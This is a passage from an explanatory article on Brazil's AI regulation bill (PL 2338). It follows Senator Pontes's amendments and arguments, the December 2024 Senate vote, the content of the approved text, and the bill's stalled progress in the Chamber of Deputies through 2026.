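Pontes's demands were close to the companies' demands. The National Confederation of Industry (CNI) and the software association Abes both spoke at the July hearing on risk classification. Pontes said there that he would act on the speakers' points if he were in Gomes's place. Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news outlet, said the CTIA failed to vote because of lobbying by technology companies and the CNI, and because of resistance from the right.

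Some senators wanted to go further than Pontes. Izalci Lucas, also of the Liberal Party, proposed limiting the law to high-risk systems (Amendment 37) and deleting the list that defined them (Amendment 40). Together, the two amendments would have left very little for the law to regulate. Viana's Amendment 2 would have stopped the authority from changing the list, whereas Pontes wanted regular reviews. Gomes rejected all three.

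Some of Pontes's concerns had support outside the industry. The Brazilian lawyers' institute, IAB, found Gomes's July text extremely complex and warned that rules based on technological standards quickly become obsolete. Like Pontes, it wanted the law to regulate uses of AI. But it asked for quick enforcement and guaranteed rights for users, so its criticism does not support removing those rights.

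The Senate's record shows who filed each amendment, but not who drafted it. Laércio Oliveira openly said that when someone brought him an idea he found excellent, he passed it on to the rapporteur as an amendment, but he was describing his own practice, not Pontes's. The Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism, has published Amendment 157, on restrictions on freedom of expression. Rogério signed that amendment, so any finding about its drafting concerns him rather than Pontes.

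### Would AI companies leave?

Pontes told the CTIA that Europe tended to restrict commercial uses of AI while the United States left them more open, and asked where the senators thought AI companies would go. He said technology companies move easily and Brazil could hardly win them back. He argued that the loss would spread to every other sector, since they all depend on technology, and that the government would collect less tax. In the interview he predicted a pro-market American law that would invite companies from restrictive countries to move there.

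The argument leaves out that the bill's duties apply to systems supplied and used in Brazil. A company that moved to Texas and sold its software to a Brazilian bank would still have to meet them, and could escape them only by giving up its Brazilian customers.

Companies do sometimes withhold products. In July 2024, while the CTIA was debating the bill, the ANPD stopped Meta from training AI on Brazilians' personal data, and Meta suspended its generative AI tools there. The ANPD lifted its ban at the end of August after Meta agreed to changes, and Meta launched its AI assistant in Brazil that October. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. He took this back within days, and OpenAI has since opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich.

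There is better evidence that strict rules stop some products from being developed. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store around the time Europe's data protection law took effect. About a third of the available apps disappeared, and launches of new ones fell by half. The study did not cover medical AI or weigh these losses against the gains in privacy. But it supports a more modest version of Pontes's argument, that Brazilian start-ups would never launch their products while large foreign companies would absorb the cost of complying. Gomes's text tried to reduce this risk with separate criteria for small firms and start-ups.

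Pontes's prediction about the United States was partly right. Gomes had cited President Biden's executive order on AI as an influence on his text, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Congress was still debating AI bills in late 2026. But in June 2026 the government intervened directly, using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) described the result as licensing in practice, although a presidential order that month had called for a voluntary framework.

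These controls affect the developers of the most powerful models, not a start-up that makes mammography software. But the start-up would not escape regulation by moving to the United States, where it would generally need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration before selling its software.

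## The December 2024 vote and the bill's course since

The CTIA approved Gomes's substitute on 5 December 2024, and the full Senate passed it five days later. Pontes missed the committee meeting, according to its minutes, and he is not among the four senators who registered their dissent on the floor. The Chamber of Deputies received the bill in March 2025, and no vote there had been reported by early December 2026.

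### The last bargain

On 2 December 2024, three days before the committee voted, senators filed 47 more amendments, none of them from Pontes. According to Senado Federal's record of the bill, Gomes accepted 18 at least in part, all from senators of the Liberal Party, Republicanos and União Brasil, three parties of the right and centre-right. He rejected all four from the Workers' Party, President Lula's party.

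The hardest dispute was over social networks. Gomes's earlier text had classified large platforms' systems for selecting and recommending content as high-risk. Opposition senators feared this would open the way to censorship. Gomes removed them from the high-risk list, and the government and opposition then let the bill go to a vote.

Bargaining over the amendments continued into December. Gomes rejected Rogério's Amendment 157, on freedom of expression, in the rulings he filed on 3 December, then accepted it in full in a second set filed on 5 December. His rulings on the other amendments did not change.

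In return, government supporters got the bill expedited. Randolfe Rodrigues and Rogério Carvalho, both of the Workers' Party, submitted requests for urgency, which lets a bill skip the usual waiting periods before a floor vote. The CTIA endorsed both requests at the meeting where it approved the substitute, and the full Senate granted them the same day. The Senate could have voted on the bill immediately but postponed the vote until 10 December.

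### The floor vote

Senators filed another 45 amendments for the floor. Esperidião Amin wrote 30 of them and withdrew 14 before the vote, and Gomes recommended rejecting all the others. Pontes wrote none of the 45.

Three parties also filed motions to take one amendment each out of the package and have senators vote on it separately. The Liberal Party's motion was for an amendment by Carlos Portinho, one of its own senators. The Workers' Party's was for an amendment by Rogério Carvalho and others, and the Progressistas' was for one by Amin. The parties withdrew all three motions, so the Senate voted on Gomes's substitute as a whole, with one change of wording in article 44.

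Party leaders had also requested a special session to debate the bill, much as Pontes had called for more hearings in June. The Senate received the request on the day of the vote and passed the bill without holding the session.

### How Pontes voted

The vote on 10 December was symbolic, a procedure in which the chair asks senators who approve to stay as they are, so silence counts as consent. Four senators objected: Cleitinho and Hamilton Mourão of Republicanos, Eduardo Girão of Novo, and Magno Malta of the Liberal Party.

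Pontes therefore did not register a dissent, although doing so was easy and a senator from his own party did. Opposing the bill would not have cut him off from his former colleagues either, since Mourão had been Bolsonaro's vice-president while Pontes was a minister.

Pontes's absence from the list of dissenters does not prove that he supported the bill. The Senate counted him in favour if he was in the chamber and said nothing, but he may have been elsewhere and taken no part in the decision.

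The morning after the vote, Pontes told the science committee that "yesterday" they had dealt with speeding up the energy transition, according to Senado Federal's transcript of 11 December. This suggests that he was at work in the Senate on the day of the vote, but he could have left before the vote itself or arrived after it.

Party discipline does not fully explain his silence, because he was evidently willing to defy his party in public when he thought it worthwhile. In February 2025 he ran for president of the Senate although his party was backing Davi Alcolumbre, and he received four votes.

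### What the Senate approved

The approved text is lighter than Pacheco's bill in some places and as firm in others.

The law would not apply to people who use AI for purely private, non-economic purposes, to systems used only for national defence, or to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market. A university group could therefore train and test a diagnostic model without meeting the law's duties, which would begin when a hospital put the model to use. This answers part of Pontes's worry about restricting research. The exclusions are in article 1, which his Amendment 62 sought to reword. Gomes accepted that amendment in part, but the record does not specify which part, so it does not show whether the exclusions came from Pontes.

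The preliminary risk assessment in Pacheco's bill became optional for most systems, though developers of general-purpose and generative AI still have to do one. The change saves work for a small firm with a harmless product, but a firm may not discover that its product is high-risk until a regulator or customer raises the question.

Recruitment, university admissions, access to essential public services and several uses by courts and police are still on the bill's high-risk list. Some items now carry conditions. A self-driving vehicle, for instance, counts as high-risk only where its use could create a relevant risk to people's physical safety. Medical AI has a similar condition. These conditions exempt trivial uses, but they also give companies more room to argue that a product falls outside the list.

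The approved text dropped recommendation systems from the high-risk list. It also says that only a specific law may regulate the circulation of online content where this could affect freedom of expression, including the use of AI to moderate or recommend content. Without that clause, the authorities could have used their power to update the list to restore the platforms' systems. No document credits Pontes with this concession.

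The text would still require companies that train commercial AI on copyrighted works to disclose which works they used and pay the rights holders, who could also refuse permission. The payment would depend partly on the company's size, and research institutions, libraries and museums could use works for non-commercial purposes without paying. *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) reported that the obligation to pay was still in the bill in November 2026. Three amendments that Pontes proposed to the copyright articles, possibly to weaken them, were rejected.

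The bill also kept its supervisory system, the SIA, in which the ANPD would cover activities that have no regulator of their own. Anvisa, for example, would regulate mammography software, so the ANPD would not need to develop medical expertise. This division fits Pontes's argument that uses of AI differ too much for one set of detailed rules, but it depends on the regulators interpreting the law consistently.

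**Penalties.** The maximum fines and the power to halt a system permanently stayed as they were in Pacheco's bill.

The changes softened the bill most in its scope and in what companies must do before they know whether a system is high-risk. A company whose product is clearly on the high-risk list would still face most of the burdens Pontes had objected to.

### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

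The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, more than three months after passing it. A special committee began work on the bill in May, with Luisa Canziani, the former rapporteur of PL 21/2020, as president and Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a Progressistas deputy for Paraíba, as rapporteur.

Ribeiro argued for a "living law" on AI at a forum in Portugal, according to PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026). Gomes had used the same phrase in April 2024, and Pontes had also argued for constant revision. Their agreement is fairly limited, however, because a law can be easy to update whether its duties are light or heavy.

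In early June 2026, Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber, said he would work to have the special committee vote by 9 June and the full Chamber by the end of the month. He thought it possible to combine freedom with some form of accountability, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026).

The plan fell through almost immediately. On 9 June, Motta said that the text was still being written and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* identified the unfinished text as Ribeiro's report.

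Motta had a practical reason to talk to the Senate first. The Senate decides on the deputies' changes, so it could restore its own version after the Chamber had spent months on a new one. But the need for an agreement also gave both houses a reason to wait.

Ribeiro meanwhile asked Congress to prioritise a separate bill on incentives for data centres, but ruled out adding those incentives to the AI bill, according to Sobreira (2026), in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*. Pontes had wanted the AI law itself to do more to promote the technology, whereas Ribeiro's approach leaves at least some of that work to other laws.

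By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) described the result as a regulatory vacuum in which companies still had to adapt immediately to strict demands from the electoral court. Wagner had raised the same problem in 2024. Its return counts against Pontes's view that waiting does little harm, because companies that want light and predictable rules do not necessarily get them when Congress delays.

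Ribeiro kept the bill on his agenda during the campaign and said Brazil could not miss the opportunity offered by the new digital economy, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported that the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber on 1 October, with 37 other proposals attached to it. Congress was also considering narrower AI bills, including one on governance in the public sector and another on using AI to monitor men who attack women.

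The elections no longer explain the whole delay, because the Chamber passed another contested digital bill after them while the AI bill was still waiting. That bill, on competition in digital markets, passed at the beginning of December 2026. Motta welcomed it on 3 December, saying that such a fast-changing market needs clear rules, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*. He stressed that the text forbids any interference in content moderation or freedom of expression, the issue that had nearly held up the AI bill in the Senate.

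If the deputies do not vote by the end of January 2027, when the current legislature closes, the bill will survive. The Chamber archives most unfinished bills at that point, but its rules exempt those that came from the Senate. The special committee would still cease to exist, so the new Chamber would have to set up another or take the bill to the floor by a different route. Deputies elected in October could also reopen questions that Ribeiro had already settled.

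### Pontes after the vote

On 11 December 2024, the morning after the Senate passed the bill, the science committee discussed a report on technical training and on Ceitec, a state-owned chip company. In his speech, Pontes spoke about industrial policy and did not mention the AI bill. He said that other countries had started making chips long ago and that Brazil would always stay behind if it followed the same route. He said Brazil should aim for new kinds of chips for AI, and lawmakers should clear the way for the industry.

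Pontes wanted Brazil to move early on chips but to follow other countries on regulation. These positions are consistent if regulation mostly slows industry down. Pacheco and the bill's other supporters rejected that premise, and Pontes offered no new evidence for it in the speech.

Pontes returned to AI policy in 2025. Every Senate committee has to evaluate one public policy each year, and on 9 July the science committee approved his proposal to examine AI in Brazil and what government policies had done for its development and for people's well-being. The review had three aims, which Flávio Arns, the chair, set out at its first hearing on 8 October, according to Senado Federal's transcript:

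- to identify the main initiatives in the 2021 AI strategy and the newer Brazilian AI plan;
- to compare their intended results with what they had achieved;
- to analyse how well they fitted the aims of the AI bill.

Pontes would normally have chaired the hearing because he had requested it, but he was travelling from an astronautics congress in Sydney to Houston. Arns took his place and said Pontes would attend the second hearing.

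The review partly concerned Pontes's own record, since the 2021 strategy dated from his time as minister. Hugo Valadares Siqueira, a director at the science ministry, praised him for it. He said that the ministry had begun updating the strategy in 2023 but that Lula then told it to concentrate on a plan with targets and money. The ministry delivered that plan, which had just over 80 actions, in August 2024. Siqueira said that 74 per cent of those listed were under way after the first year. This figure does not measure whether the actions had worked, which was the harder question in Pontes's proposal.

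Siqueira also gave some support to Pontes's warnings about obsolescence. He called the plan a living document and said that within about a year the ministry had found that some things it had treated as absolute truths were not the right approach.

The third aim is the best clue to how Pontes regarded the bill after the vote. His proposal cited the text the Senate had approved, including its reference to putting people at the centre, and used the bill's aims as a standard for judging government policy. He was no longer asking the Senate to reconsider the text. He may have accepted its aims and still thought its duties too heavy, since neither the speech nor the proposal shows a change in his position on those duties.

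He may have to take a clearer position later. His term runs until early 2031, so if the deputies amend the bill and return it to the Senate before then, he can vote on their changes.
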